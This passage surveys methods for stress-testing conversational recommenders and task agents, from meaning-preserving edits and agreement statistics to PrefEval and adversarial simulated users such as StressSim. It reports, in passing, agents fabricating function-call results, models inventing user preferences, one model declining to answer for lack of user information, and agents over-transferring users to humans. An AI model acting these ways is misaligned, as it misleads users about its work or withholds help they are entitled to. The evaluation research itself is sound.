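One remedy is to tightly limit what the model can change. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) describes conversations in which a user first gives a wrong detail and later corrects it. A language model supplies the wrong detail, and a second model accepts it only if it differs from the original by one value in one place. The check rejects "48 of her closest friends" as a replacement for "48" because it adds information. By the same standard, a tester could change "I like watching horror movies" to "I like watching comedy movies", but not to "I like watching horror movies with my children". This method works well for tests that change the user's answer, but it can't produce a paraphrase, which has to change many words while keeping every value.

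### Scoring how much meaning an edit preserves

If a harmless-looking edit changes a system's output, the system may be over-sensitive, or the edit may not have been harmless. Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed a way to set one against the other. They worked on machine translation, where an attacker changes a few words of a sentence to spoil its translation. Let s be the similarity between the original sentence and the altered one, from 0 to 1. Let t be the similarity between the system's original translation and a human reference, and t' the same figure after the edit. The relative loss is

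d = max(0, (t − t') / t)

and the success of the attack is s + d. A total above 1 means that d is greater than 1 − s, so the edit destroyed more of the output's meaning than of the input's.

The score can reverse the order of two attacks. On one French-to-English system, replacing words with those that did the most damage reduced translation quality by 26%, but it also made changes such as "Pourquoi" ("why") to "construisant" ("building"). Similarity to the original was 0.74, which added to the quality loss gives a total of about 1.00. Swapping letters inside words, so that "Pourquoi" became "Puorquoi", reduced quality slightly less, by 24%, but left the input more recognisable, with a similarity of 0.87 and a total of 1.10. The same sum suits same-answer tests of dialogue, with the loss measured on the recommendations. It doesn't suit changed-answer tests, where the edit is supposed to destroy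 the old meaning.

The check then depends on how the tester measures s. Michel and colleagues had people rate 900 pairs of French sentences from 0 to 5, with a third rater settling disagreements, and compared the ratings with three automatic measures. chrF, which counts the short runs of characters that two texts share, correlated best with the human ratings, at 0.586. METEOR, which matches words and their synonyms, reached 0.440, and BLEU, which matches exact words, reached 0.415. On English sentences, chrF's lead over METEOR was small (0.497 against 0.478) and not statistically significant. A third of the French edits were swapped letters, which favour a measure based on characters.

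chrF is close to useless for checking altered preferences. With the usual settings (runs of one to six characters, ignoring spaces and weighting recall above precision), "I do not like watching horror movies" scores about 92 out of 100 against "I like watching horror movies", while the faithful rewording "I enjoy watching scary films" scores about 30. Michel and colleagues report that 90% of the French pairs people rated 4 or 5 scored above 78. A tester who used 78 as a cut-off would accept the reversal as harmless and reject the paraphrase.

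Measures based on word meanings can err in the same direction. Niu and Bansal represented each conversation as the average of its word vectors, the lists of numbers a model uses to stand for words. With the vectors of their main model, VHRED, the similarity between original and altered conversations was 0.96 after negation and 0.98 after antonyms, but only 0.70 after neural paraphrase.

### When the filter is at fault

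Many attack programs use a similarity model as a filter and keep an altered sentence only if its score exceeds a threshold. Morris (2020), in *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the filter can be fooled like any other model. In one of his examples, a program has to judge whether "Two men are sitting down" follows from a statement that two bearded men sit side by side. An edit changes the quoted sentence to "Two women are standing down". The program correctly changes its answer to contradiction, but the filter rates the two sentences as similar, so the usual procedure would record the correct answer as a fault.

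To find out how often this happens, Morris attacked the filters themselves, replacing at least three words in a sentence with antonyms and checking whether the similarity score stayed above the threshold. He then varied the threshold and compared how often these attacks succeeded with how often ordinary synonym attacks succeeded under the same filter. As the threshold falls, a good filter lets through many of the synonym edits before many of the antonym edits. Morris tested two filters: the Universal Sentence Encoder, which turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and BERTScore, which compares sentences word by word. The encoder did better in all nine comparisons, but the margin varied from clear (0.730 against 0.590 on a scale where higher is better) to negligible (0.383 against 0.382), and Morris considered neither filter especially good.

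Synonym attacks succeeded more than twice as often as antonym attacks at any given threshold, so he thought most published attacks probably expose real faults. His experiments used 100 examples per dataset and models that are now old. Newer filters may do better, but a language model that judges paraphrases can also make mistakes, so the tester should measure its error rate on edits known to change the meaning.

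### Human labels and how far they agree

Researchers still judge these filters against human judgment, though people need a precise question. *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026) reports a fairly careful check of reworded instructions for language-model agents. Three annotators labelled 328 pairs, drawn from 29 types of paraphrase, according to whether both instructions set the same task. They worked separately, before anyone had run an agent, and their guidelines didn't indicate which answer would favour the benchmark. One weakness is that all three belonged to the research group that built the benchmark. Of the 328 pairs, 319 (97.3%) passed. If the full set of 6,554 paraphrases has the same failure rate, about 180 of them set a different task.

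Agreement between labellers can look better than it is. Suppose two people each label 95% of pairs "same meaning" and assign their labels at random. They will still agree on 0.95² + 0.05² of the pairs, or 90.5%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e)

where p is the share of pairs on which they agree and e the share expected by chance. If these two labellers agree on 94% of pairs, κ is only 0.37, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

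*Brittlebench* (2026), which tests how sensitive language models are to prompt wording, reports raw agreement of 0.940 between human annotators and a language-model judge. The judge found only five failures in 2,400 altered prompts. The agreement figure is weak evidence that the judge can spot a bad edit, because a judge that approved everything would have matched the annotators just as often if they had approved 94% of the prompts. For paraphrases, *Brittlebench* also reports a kappa of 0.678 on a five-point scale, weighted so that large disagreements count more than small ones, which is better evidence because kappa corrects for chance agreement.

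A tester can make the labels more informative by shuffling rewordings and reversals together. Both answers are then common, chance agreement falls towards 50%, and a labeller who approves everything is easy to detect.

### One test item from start to finish

The procedure below combines these precautions. It assumes a conversation in which the recommender has asked what the user likes to watch.

1. Choose the source turn and record the preference it states. "I like watching horror movies" gives genre = horror, attitude = likes. Read the earlier turns too. If the user has already said that they love scary films, a reversal here will make them contradict themselves, and another turn would be better.

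2. Edit the record, then the sentence. For a changed-answer item, set the attitude to "dislikes" and write "I don't like watching horror movies". For its same-answer partner, leave the record alone and write "I enjoy watching scary films". Change nothing else.

3. Write down the expected output before running any system. After the reversal, the share of horror films in the first ten should fall by at least 0.2. After the rewording, the recommendations should vary no more than they do when the system answers the original message twice.

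4. Check the meaning. Give the conversation with the altered answer to two people who know neither the intended record nor any system's output, and have each write down what the user likes and dislikes. Compare their notes with the record, ask a third person to settle disagreements, and calculate kappa for the whole batch.

5. Check that the message is natural. Ask the same people whether someone might plausibly have typed it at that point, and mix in unaltered messages for comparison. In the CoCo study, people accepted only 87% of the real ones as human-like. A deliberate typo is acceptable, but "I enjoy watching revulsion films" isn't.

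6. Keep the item if it passes both checks, and otherwise discard it and note why. If one half of a pair fails, discard the other half as well. Reversals will probably fail more often than rewordings, and a test set that kept the surviving halves would no longer apply both kinds of edit to the same conversations.

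## Scoring preference satisfaction, and what three recommenders showed

Montazeralghaem and Allan scored the recommenders' outputs with three standard measures of how well a system ranks items. All three compare the ranking with one recorded correct item, usually the film or book that the human recommender suggested at that point in the dialogue.

### Three measures of a ranked list

Suppose the correct film is *The Last Exorcism* and a system produces this list:

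1. *Saw*
2. *Old*
3. *The Last Exorcism*
4. *Halloween*
5. *Get Out*

The simplest measure, hit@k, is 1 if the correct item is among the system's first k recommendations and 0 otherwise. Here hit@1 is 0 and hit@5 is 1. Averaged over a test set, hit@k is the share of conversations in which the system put the correct item in its first k. Some papers call it Recall@k.

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR@k) also accounts for position. Each list scores 1 divided by the rank of the correct item, or 0 if the item is outside the first k, and MRR@k is the average over all lists. This list scores 1/3.

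NDCG@k (normalised discounted cumulative gain) penalises lower positions more gently. A correct item at rank i adds 1/log₂(i + 1) to the list's total, which we divide by the highest total any ordering could give. With a single correct item that maximum is 1, so this list scores 1/log₂ 4, or 0.5. If the system put the correct film first in a second conversation, its averages over the two would be 0.5 for hit@1, 0.67 for MRR@5 and 0.75 for NDCG@5.

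When k is 1 and there is one correct item, the three measures are identical, because the correct item scores 1 in first place and 0 anywhere else. Montazeralghaem and Allan's 2023 results therefore likely contain a misprint, since for one model and one kind of edit they give a hit@1 of 0.0345 but an NDCG@1 of 0.0971, which is also the figure printed for NDCG@10.

### The 2023 results

The experiment used a toolkit of ready-made models and datasets. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *CRSLab*, put 18 models and six collections of dialogues into a common format, because researchers had been working with different data, goals and techniques. Montazeralghaem and Allan took three recommenders from it:

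- The ReDial model (2018), which came out with the dialogues of the same name, combines an autoencoder, a network that here fills in a user's unknown tastes from the known ones, with a component that analyses sentiment.
- KBRD (2019) looks up the films and other things a user mentions in the knowledge graph DBpedia.
- KGSF (2020) uses DBpedia together with a second graph that connects related words.

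They trained each model for 50 passes through the training data and tested it on a held-out tenth of the dialogues. They allowed up to 256 words per message so that the added sentences wouldn't be cut off. All three designs predate today's language-model recommenders, so the results are not a guide to current systems.

These are the hit@1 scores on OpenDialKG:

| Input | ReDial model | KBRD | KGSF |
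|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0117 | 0.2271 | 0.2220 |
| Reworded | 0.0016 | 0.2144 | 0.2093 |
| Detail added | 0.0008 | 0.1119 | 0.0864 |
| Preference reversed | 0.0101 | 0.2178 | 0.2203 |
| Contradiction added | 0.0144 | 0.2407 | 0.2229 |

Rewording the answer lowered KBRD's and KGSF's scores little. Adding detail cut KBRD's score by half and KGSF's by 61%, although the correct item was supposed to stay the same. The ReDial model was so rarely right even before the answers were altered that changes in its score show very little.

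The effects on the ReDial dialogues were smaller, at least in absolute terms. KBRD's hit@1 fell from 0.0389 to 0.0358 after rewording and to 0.0331 after added detail, while KGSF's fell from 0.0347 to 0.0345 and 0.0289. After reversal, hit@1 was 0.0345 for KBRD and 0.0358 for KGSF, and after contradiction it was 0.0358 and 0.0345. Rewording slightly raised both systems' hit@10, while added detail lowered KBRD's from 0.1825 to 0.1593 and KGSF's from 0.1814 to 0.1563.

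The last two kinds of edit surprised Montazeralghaem and Allan most. They had expected scores to fall sharply, but the scores barely changed, and KBRD's rose on OpenDialKG when the user contradicted themselves. They concluded that the systems were poor at taking users' preferences into account, and suggested that a better system would need to identify which words in an answer matter and reason about them, for example by deciding which film "it" refers to.

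That conclusion is probably right about KBRD, but the way the model works supports it better than the scores do.

### Where the word "not" gets lost

KBRD's recommender never receives the user's sentence. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Knowledge-Based Recommender Dialog System*, represent a user u as a set of entities:

T = {e₁, e₂, …, eₙ}

The entities are the films mentioned in the conversation and anything else in it, such as a director or genre, that a program can match to a DBpedia entry. "I like science fiction movies", for instance, contributes the entry for science fiction film. The model gives each entity a vector and mixes in the vectors of its neighbours in the graph. It then represents the user as a weighted average of the entities' vectors and ranks films by how well they match that average. The weights depend only on those vectors, so the surrounding words can't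 influence the weights.

KBRD's recommender reduces both "I do like The Exorcist" and "I do not like The Exorcist" to the set {*The Exorcist*}. The same set always produces the same ranking, so a film the user hates counts the same way as one they love. A separate component reads the full text and writes the reply, so "not" can affect how KBRD phrases its suggestion but not which film the recommender ranks first.

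KGSF is harder to diagnose. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Conversational Recommender Systems via Knowledge Graph based Semantic Fusion*, observe that KBRD and the ReDial model recommend on the basis of items or entities alone, and they designed KGSF to use the words as well. It computes one vector v from the words and another n from the entities, and combines them as

p = βv + (1 − β)n

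where the model calculates β, a number between 0 and 1, for each conversation. The words do make a difference. On the ReDial dialogues KBRD put the correct film in its first ten in 15.0% of all test cases, but in only 8.5% of those where nobody had yet mentioned a film. KGSF scored 18.3% and 17.4%.

Even so, KGSF has at least two weaknesses with negation. One is that its word vector is a weighted sum that ignores word order. "I like *Saw* but not *Halloween*" and "I like *Halloween* but not *Saw*" contain the same words and entities, so they produce the same p. The model could learn that a user said "not" without learning which film it applied to.

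The other weakness concerns antonyms. The word graph, ConceptNet, links words to their opposites as well as their synonyms. Zhou and colleagues left out the labels on these links because there were many kinds and most had no direct use for recommendation, so the network blends each word's vector with those of its neighbours, whatever the relation between them. If the graph connects "love" and "hate" as opposites, blending will tend to make their vectors more alike, which is unhelpful when a tester swaps one for the other.

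The model also seems to give little weight to words about what a user has already watched. In Zhou and colleagues' own example, a user turns down a suggestion because they have seen it, and the model assigns only small weights to "have" and "seen", though it does then recommend something else.

The entity account fits most of the pattern in the table. Reversing a preference or adding "But I'm not in the mood to watch it" usually leaves the entities unchanged, so the scores should stay about the same. Rewording can remove an entity, for instance by changing "horror" to "scary", which would explain a small fall. Added detail introduces several new entities, including a film and a genre that the user says they dislike, and the recommender treats them as things the user wants. This would account for the steep fall and for the recommendation of *The Fast and the Furious* in the published example.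 Niu and Bansal's DynoNet, which apparently attended only to names, had a similar weakness.

If an edit only inserts "not", KBRD's score shouldn't change, but it fell from 0.2271 to 0.2178 after reversal and rose to 0.2407 after contradiction. The program that matches words to DBpedia may have found different entries in the edited text.

Anyone repeating the test should check that the entities are marked again after each edit. According to *User-Centric Conversational Recommendation with Multi-Aspect User Modeling* (2022), the datasets it uses come with the entities already marked. If a tester edits a sentence but keeps the old marks, KBRD receives the same input as before and will pass every same-answer test because the edit never reached it. In the 2023 test, added detail halved KBRD's score, so the new entities must have reached the model.

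One remedy is to record the user's attitude toward each entity. *Towards Empathetic Conversational Recommender Systems* (2024) labels every film mentioned in the dialogue by whether the user liked it. The ReDial model's sentiment component serves a similar purpose, so of the three recommenders, ReDial had the best chance of detecting a reversal. But its hit@1 was near 1% on both datasets, which is too low to tell whether it did.

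### What the hit rate cannot detect

After editing a conversation, Montazeralghaem and Allan still counted how often the system recommended the item recorded for the original conversation. They didn't count how often the system's output changed, although their definition of the four scenarios compares R' with R.

Ten dialogues are enough to show the difference. In each, the user asks for a horror film, and the tester changes the answer so that the user rejects horror. Before the change, three imaginary systems all recommend the recorded film in dialogues 1 and 2 and another horror film in the other eight, so each has a hit@1 of 0.2.

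- System A ignores the edit and repeats all ten recommendations.
- System B repeats the first two but replaces the other eight with comedies.
- System C replaces all ten with different horror films, none of them the recorded one.

| After the edit | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits on the recorded film | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| First picks that changed | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| Horror films recommended | 10 | 2 | 10 |
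| Users served properly before and after | 0 | 8 | 0 |

A and B are equally insensitive to the user by the original measure, though B responded correctly in eight of ten cases. C recommended horror to every user who had just rejected the genre, yet it looks the most responsive because its score fell to zero.

The published scores are just as inconclusive, because they are compatible with both a system that ignored the reversal and one that responded to it most of the time. Montazeralghaem and Allan don't say how many recommendations they tested on OpenDialKG, but the hit rates for KBRD and KGSF are all consistent with 1,180. If that was the total, KGSF had 262 hits before the reversal and 260 after it. If the same 260 conversations produced hits both times, KGSF could have changed its first pick in as few as two conversations or as many as 920. If some misses also turned into hits, it could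 have changed even more.

Reversing a user's preference also leaves the tester without a correct item to look for. The recorded film was recommended to a user who liked *The Exorcist*, and there is no recorded recommendation for a user who didn't. A lower score might mean that the system interpreted the reversal correctly, or that the edited sentence disrupted its processing so badly that it picked films at random.

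The hit rate after a reversal contains some information when read by itself rather than as a difference. KBRD's 0.2178 means that it still ranked the item suggested to the original user first in about 22% of the altered conversations. The system failed in any of these cases where the edit really had ruled out that item, but the number is unknown because the edits weren't checked.

The measure works better for same-answer tests. If an edit leaves the user's preference unchanged, the recorded item is still correct, so a lower score means the edit made the system less accurate. The large drop from added detail is therefore the sounder of the two main findings, subject to the doubts already raised about how the added sentences were written.

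### What the recorded item is worth

Even in unaltered conversations, the item the human recommender mentioned is a narrow standard for judging a system's suggestion. Chen and colleagues include a conversation in which a user says they really enjoyed *A Nightmare on Elm Street* when they were younger. KBRD suggests *Halloween*, while the human recommender had mentioned *Happy Death Day*. A fan of slasher films could be happy with either, but hit@1 would count *Halloween* as a miss.

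He, Steck and colleagues (2023) point out in *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Conversational Recommenders* that the usual scoring counts every film the human recommender mentions as a correct answer, even if the recommender isn't recommending it. In one of their conversations, the recommender brings up *Terminator* again only to talk about it, and a system still gets credit for recommending it. A program that only repeated films already mentioned in the conversation outscored most of the existing models. When only films that nobody had mentioned yet counted, the models' correct first-place recommendations fell by more than 60% on average.

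Repeated items are a particular problem for a reversal test. A system that copies film titles will keep naming *The Exorcist* after the user says they dislike it, and it gets credit if *The Exorcist* is also the recorded item. He et al. studied ReDial, a smaller collection called INSPIRED, and film requests from Reddit. They didn't study OpenDialKG, so the share of KBRD's and KGSF's hits there that came from repetition is unknown.

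With repeats removed, even GPT-4, a strong model at the time, scored very low on new items. Its first pick matched the recorded film in 4.6% of the ReDial cases. A reversal test that counted only hits would therefore ignore what GPT-4 did in the other 95%.

In Mahmud and colleagues' review of studies with real users, satisfaction was the most common measure. It appeared in 18 of 23 studies, usually through a questionnaire after the conversation. A tester working with recorded dialogues can't use a questionnaire, because the original user is no longer available and the altered answers don't come from a real person. The tester has to judge satisfaction from the preferences stated in the text.

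### Scores that follow the preference

Four other scores avoid most of these problems. None needs a recorded item, but the last three need someone to write down what the user wants, as in the procedure for building a test item.

The most direct score is agreement between R and R', which the tester compares with the agreement between repeated runs on the original input.

In *RobustExplain*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of score to the explanations language models give for a recommendation. They altered the record of what a user had bought or looked at, then compared the explanations from before and after the change on shared vocabulary, shared key terms, phrasing and length. Four open models scored between 0.49 and 0.53 on a combined scale where 1 means no change.

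A higher score might not have been better. One of the edits replaces up to half of a user's history with items from other categories to imitate a change of taste, and a good explanation should change in response. Scores also fell by only 1.7% between the mildest and most severe edits, so much of the difference between explanations may have been ordinary variation in wording. Repeated runs on the same history would show how large that variation is.

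The second score, the violation rate at k, is the share of altered conversations in which at least one of the system's first k recommendations is something the user's altered answer rules out. In the ten dialogues above, with k = 1, it is 100% for systems A and C and 20% for B. This score comes closest to what users would complain about, but a system can reach 0% by recommending nothing, so the tester also has to record whether it made a usable suggestion.

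The third is the share of stated constraints that a recommendation meets. Suppose a user wants a horror film from before 1990 that is under two hours long and isn't about possession. *Halloween* (1978) meets all four constraints. *Saw* (2004) meets three and scores 0.75, and *The Exorcist* meets only two, since it runs slightly over two hours. This average gives credit for near misses, but it can hide the failure the test was designed to find. If the user has just added the constraint about possession and the system breaks only that one, it still scores 0.75. The tester should therefore report separately whether the system met the altered constraint.

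The fourth is joint success, the share of pairs in which the system gives a suitable recommendation for both the original answer and the altered one. It can't be calculated from the two separate averages. If a system suits 60% of the original users and 50% of the altered ones, it may have handled both versions correctly in anywhere from 10% to 50% of the pairs. A system that always recommends horror can do well on users who want horror, but it fails every pair in which the altered user rejects the genre.

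Joint success is also the hardest of the four to inflate. The constant recommender, the random one and the one that recommends nothing all score badly on it. However, it requires someone to decide what counts as suitable for every altered answer, either from the genres and dates in a catalogue or by asking people.

### Testing language models on stated preferences

The entity explanation doesn't apply to recommenders built on language models, which read the whole conversation. He et al. tested this by removing different parts of the text. When they kept the film titles and deleted everything else, Recall@5 fell by more than 60% on average. When they deleted the titles or replaced them with random ones, the GPT models' Recall@5 fell by less than 10%. These models were therefore relying mainly on what people said about their tastes.

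That is encouraging, because a model has to process the words to detect a "not", but it doesn't prove that the model responds correctly to one. The result with random titles might even indicate over-stability, since the models found the recorded film almost as often when the conversation named the wrong films. The rest of the text may have contained enough clues, and the score again counted only hits.

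In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?*, Zhao, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested preference-following more directly with a benchmark called PrefEval. It contains 1,000 pairs of a preference and a later question, chosen so that an ordinary helpful answer would probably go against the preference. In one example, a user says "I don't like jazz" and later asks what to do in New Orleans. An assistant that ignored the first message is likely to suggest a jazz club. The ReDial data seldom tests this because it contains few dislikes.

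Each preference comes in three forms. The user may state it outright, reveal it by accepting or rejecting options that the assistant offers, or let it slip in a conversation about something else. Zhao and colleagues then inserted unrelated exchanges from real chat logs before asking the question. A language model judged the answers for four kinds of failure:

- The answer breaks the preference without any sign of having noticed it.
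- It breaks the preference after attributing a different one to the user.
- It acknowledges the right preference and breaks it anyway.
- It respects the preference but gives no useful help.

The last category identifies assistants that avoid mistakes by recommending nothing. Zhao and colleagues checked 200 of the judgments by hand and disagreed with 5% of them.

The models, all from 2024 or earlier, did badly unless prompted. With preferences stated outright, accuracy fell from around 80% to below 30% after only five intervening turns. These are the results for restaurant questions after ten turns, with and without a sentence reminding the model to consider the user's earlier preferences:

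| Model | No reminder | Reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% |

Most of the failures without a reminder were of the first kind. The large gains with a reminder show that Gemini and o1-preview could usually find the preference in the conversation but didn't apply it unprompted. After 300 turns, the reminder no longer helped Claude (2%) or Gemini (5%), while o1-preview still reached 98%. Newer models may do much better, so these figures mainly illustrate what such a test can distinguish.

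Reminders and similar prompts also produced new errors that a single accuracy figure would not have shown. Models became more likely to invent preferences, and Claude 3 Sonnet often declined to answer on the grounds that it lacked information about the user.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the model follows a user's change of mind, by placing a conflicting preference earlier in a 100-turn conversation. The model followed the later preference more often than when the earlier one was on an unrelated subject or when there was no other preference. They suggest that additional preferences draw the model's attention to what the user wants. The finding is weaker evidence that the model updates to a new preference than it seems, because they scored only the later preference. A stricter test would use the same two statements in both orders and require the model to follow whichever came last.

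The main PrefEval test has a similar gap. An assistant that never recommended jazz to anybody would pass the New Orleans question. Pairing that question with the same one from a user who loves jazz, and giving credit only when the assistant gets both right, would expose this.

Both kinds of test give the system the preference in advance, whereas *UserBench* (2025) makes the system discover it. A simulated traveller first gives only the basic facts of a trip and what they need, such as a hotel or a flight. The traveller hints at a preference, without stating it outright, when the system asks about the relevant aspect of the trip or after a set number of turns without progress. A system can fail by asking too little or by misreading a hint, and a replayed conversation would not reveal the first fault.

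Two more recent tests overlap with parts of this work. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* tests updating, with users who correct an earlier detail, and Öncel and colleagues' edited profiles test removing an interest. Neither repeats the four scenarios, and it is unclear whether anyone has run those on a current language model. We can't predict from the 2023 scores how such a model would do. It would receive the "not" that KBRD's recommender never received, but PrefEval's results show that a model can be given a preference and still not apply it in its answer.

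## Simulated difficult users, from written behaviours to automatic search

In one test conversation, a simulated tourist books a table for six at the Lucky Star, a restaurant in Cambridge, for noon on Sunday. The agent confirms it. The tourist also needs a train, and next asks about a time "after 16:45 on Monday" without mentioning trains. The agent cancels the restaurant booking and makes a new one for Monday at 17:00.

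*Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation* (Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio, 2026) presents this conversation as one of the agent failures found with StressSim, a program that searches for ways a difficult user can cause them. A tester who altered one recorded message would probably not have found it. The question was easy to misread because it followed a restaurant booking, and the outcome also depended on what the user said next. When the agent announced the new Monday booking, the tourist could have objected and asked for the Sunday table back, but the simulated tourist ignored the announcement and asked about trains to London.

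A replayed dialogue ends with the system's output R', but in a live conversation R' becomes part of the context C and influences the user's next message, which influences the agent's next action. Some difficult user behaviours also need several turns. A user loses patience only after a delay or a failure, and a half-finished message is a fair test only if the user supplies the rest later.

### Four behaviours written by hand

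In choosing their four kinds of difficult behaviour, Shim and colleagues left out physical aggression, fraud and toxic content. Underneath all four is a cooperative user simulator run by GPT-4.1-mini, and each behaviour changes this simulator in a different way:

- For unavailable requests, a language model reads the goal and adds three wishes that the agent's software can't fulfil, such as a window seat on a train when the booking function has no seat option. The user still has the original goal and wants the extras only if the agent can provide them.
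- For digression, a model writes a remark in the voice of a randomly chosen persona, and the simulator merges it with the ordinary message. It may be a question, an opinion or a piece of personal news. If the agent ignores it, the user complains.
- Impatience has two triggers. Either the agent says that it has failed, or the user has supplied all the information and the task still isn't finished. Each trigger makes an insult, a threat or a demand to hurry more likely, and after the first outburst the user stays cynical.
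- For incomplete messages, a model shortens the user's text in the style of real chat logs, or a program cuts it off at a random point.

A tracker keeps these users fair to the agent. It splits the user's goal into pieces of information. For a train booking, these are the destination, departure station, day, latest arrival time and number of people. After each message, the tracker marks the pieces the user has conveyed. If a cut-off message loses a piece, the tracker leaves that piece unmarked and the simulator repeats it later. If the simulator tries to end the conversation with pieces still unmarked, another component adds them to its message. An ending verifier catches users who say "yes, please go ahead" and leave before the agent can make the booking.

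After each conversation, GPT-4o-mini used the same list of pieces for the goal alignment check. Shim and colleagues examined 1,230 conversations and found 37 that had failed the check. In 18 of them the checker was wrong, for example because it didn't connect "Wi-Fi" with the internet access in the goal. In ten, the user never mentioned a fallback plan, typically because the agent had found the first choice. In the other nine, the user left out background remarks, such as that they were getting into gaming. By this account, none of the users in these 37 conversations withheld anything the agent needed.

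Rerunning failed conversations until the fallback comes up could favour runs where the agent missed the first choice, but ten cases in 1,230 are too few to matter much. A graduate student also labelled 40 conversations by hand, and these labels correlated at 0.77 with the checker's.

### What the behaviours did to agents

The tests covered 89 MultiWOZ tasks that need bookings of more than one kind, and 157 of the 165 tasks in τ-bench. Each agent attempted every task four times and could take at most 30 steps, counting both function calls and messages. These are the success rates in percent, with MultiWOZ before the slash and τ-bench after it:

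| Agent | Cooperative | Unavailable requests | Digression | Impatience | Incomplete messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.7 / 45.5 | 89.3 / 41.7 | 89.3 / 39.5 | 90.7 / 45.1 | 88.2 / 45.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 77.8 / 41.4 | 62.4 / 36.8 | 57.3 / 32.3 | 69.4 / 37.6 | 69.9 / 39.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.6 / 21.8 | 54.8 / 18.5 | 49.4 / 14.7 | 47.5 / 17.8 | 48.6 / 16.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 48.3 / 27.9 | 47.2 / 26.6 | 27.2 / 20.4 | 41.0 / 24.8 | 26.1 / 30.1 |
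| GPT-4.1-nano | 23.6 / 12.0 | 16.9 / 10.0 | 9.8 / 6.8 | 26.7 / 8.8 | 14.7 / 8.0 |

Digression did the most damage, lowering agents' success rates by an average of 29.1% relative to their rates with cooperative users, or about 11 percentage points. The average relative drops were 18% for incomplete messages, 12% for unavailable requests and 11% for impatience. Weak agents raise these averages. GPT-4.1-nano lost 58% of its MultiWOZ successes when users digressed, while GPT-4.1-mini lost 4%.

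The step limit explains part of the effect. GPT-4.1-nano ignored users' remarks more than the other agents did and drew the most complaints. The share of its MultiWOZ conversations that failed by running out of steps rose from 15% to 44%. When Shim and colleagues allowed 50 steps, GPT-4.1-nano's success rate with digressive users rose only to 12.6%, compared with 22.5% for cooperative users. Qwen3-30B reached 34.6% with digressive users, compared with 47.8% for cooperative users.

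Other behaviours caused different errors. Faced with impatient users, GPT-4.1-mini apologised in 14% of its MultiWOZ messages instead of 1%, and every apology used up a step. When users asked for unavailable services, Qwen3-235B made up the results of function calls 1.13 times per MultiWOZ conversation, compared with 0.33 times for cooperative users. Incomplete messages led most agents to call functions with parameters that don't exist. This happened on MultiWOZ, where agents have to look up the documentation, but almost never on τ-bench, where the prompt contains it.

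A few scores rose, but these gains may be due to chance. GPT-4.1-nano scored 3.1 points higher with impatient MultiWOZ users than with cooperative ones at the 30-step limit, but 3.1 points lower at the 50-step limit.

Combining two behaviours lowered GPT-4.1-mini's score more than their separate effects would suggest. On MultiWOZ, the score fell by 3.4 points with digression alone, 4.5 with incomplete messages alone and 16.6 with both. On τ-bench, it fell by 6.0 points with digression, 0.4 with impatience and 11.7 with both. Shim and colleagues consider both pairs less natural than the others, since people in a hurry seldom stop to chat. The more plausible pair of incomplete messages and unavailable requests still lowered the MultiWOZ score by 14.6 points, compared with 4.5 and 3.4 separately.

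A simpler simulator would have missed much of this. When Shim and colleagues only described the behaviours in the simulator's prompt, GPT-4.1-mini completed 87.6% of the MultiWOZ tasks with a user who both digressed and sent incomplete messages, compared with 76.1% under the full design. Human annotators found the full version more realistic than the prompt-only version in about 70% of comparisons, but they did not compare it with real customers.

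The main results can't show whether agents give up on difficult users. τ-bench lets an agent transfer the user to a human, but agents overused this option, so Shim and colleagues removed it, along with the eight tasks that require it. In an earlier trial of 240 conversations per user type, GPT-4.1-mini transferred 17 cooperative users, 58 who asked for unavailable services and 87 impatient ones.

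Training on a mixture of cooperative and difficult users raised the small model's score with unavailable requests from 61.2% to 85.7%, and the model did slightly better with cooperative users too. But the same simulator supplied the users for training and testing, so the result is weak evidence that the model could handle difficulties nobody had written down.

### Searching for a difficult user

*UserSWE* (2026) tests coding agents with manually written personas, who describe a bug clearly or vaguely and differ in how firmly they hold a theory about its cause. It takes the personas' frequencies from real sessions, which makes the mix of users more realistic but doesn't add any kind of user that the personas' writers hadn't imagined.

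A program can generate difficult users instead, but some of them may be unfair to the agent. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) includes a generated persona instructed to "derail" the agent's procedure and to withhold the order number when the agent asks for it. An agent that fails with this customer may have done nothing wrong. An automatic search for difficult users will keep finding such cases unless it rules them out.

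StressSim divides the simulated user into three parts, each run by a language model. A tracker splits the goal into sub-goals and labels each one as not attempted, in progress, completed, failed or affected by a user error. A planner uses these labels and the conversation to decide what the user should reveal or ask for next, what tone to take, whether to make a mistake, and whether to stop. A writer turns the plan into a message without seeing the rest of the conversation. The search changes only the planner's instructions, which describe tactics and must not contain facts about the task.

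Two kinds of condition decide whether a conversation is valid. The user must have conveyed every piece of information the task requires, by stating it or by explicitly accepting it when the agent brings it up. The user must also sound natural, avoid contradictions, let the task progress, avoid excessive repetition and genuinely pursue the goal. A language model judges all of these. Let C be 1 if the conversation meets every condition and 0 if it fails any of them. (In this formula C no longer stands for the context.) If the task has m sub-tasks and Sⱼ is 1 when the agent completes sub-task j, the score that the search maximises is

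R = −(S₁ + … + Sₘ)/m − β(1 − C)

with β set to 5. Suppose a task has four sub-tasks. If the agent completes one in a valid conversation, R is −0.25, which is better for the search than the −1 it gets when the agent completes all four. If the agent completes none but the user broke a condition, R is −5. Because the first term always lies between −1 and 0, any β above 1 ranks every valid conversation above every invalid one. Partial credit for failed sub-tasks also guides the search when the agent still completes part of the task.

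The search then runs separately for each task and each agent:

1. A language model writes several variants of a starting set of instructions.
2. Each variant plays the user in one conversation with the agent and receives a score R.
3. The search takes the best variants that produced valid conversations. A language model revises them after reading which sub-tasks the agent failed, where the user broke a condition, and extracts from the conversation.
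4. The revised variants play the user in turn, and the highest scorers from the old and new groups survive.

After four rounds and 20 trial conversations per task, the best surviving instructions become the test.

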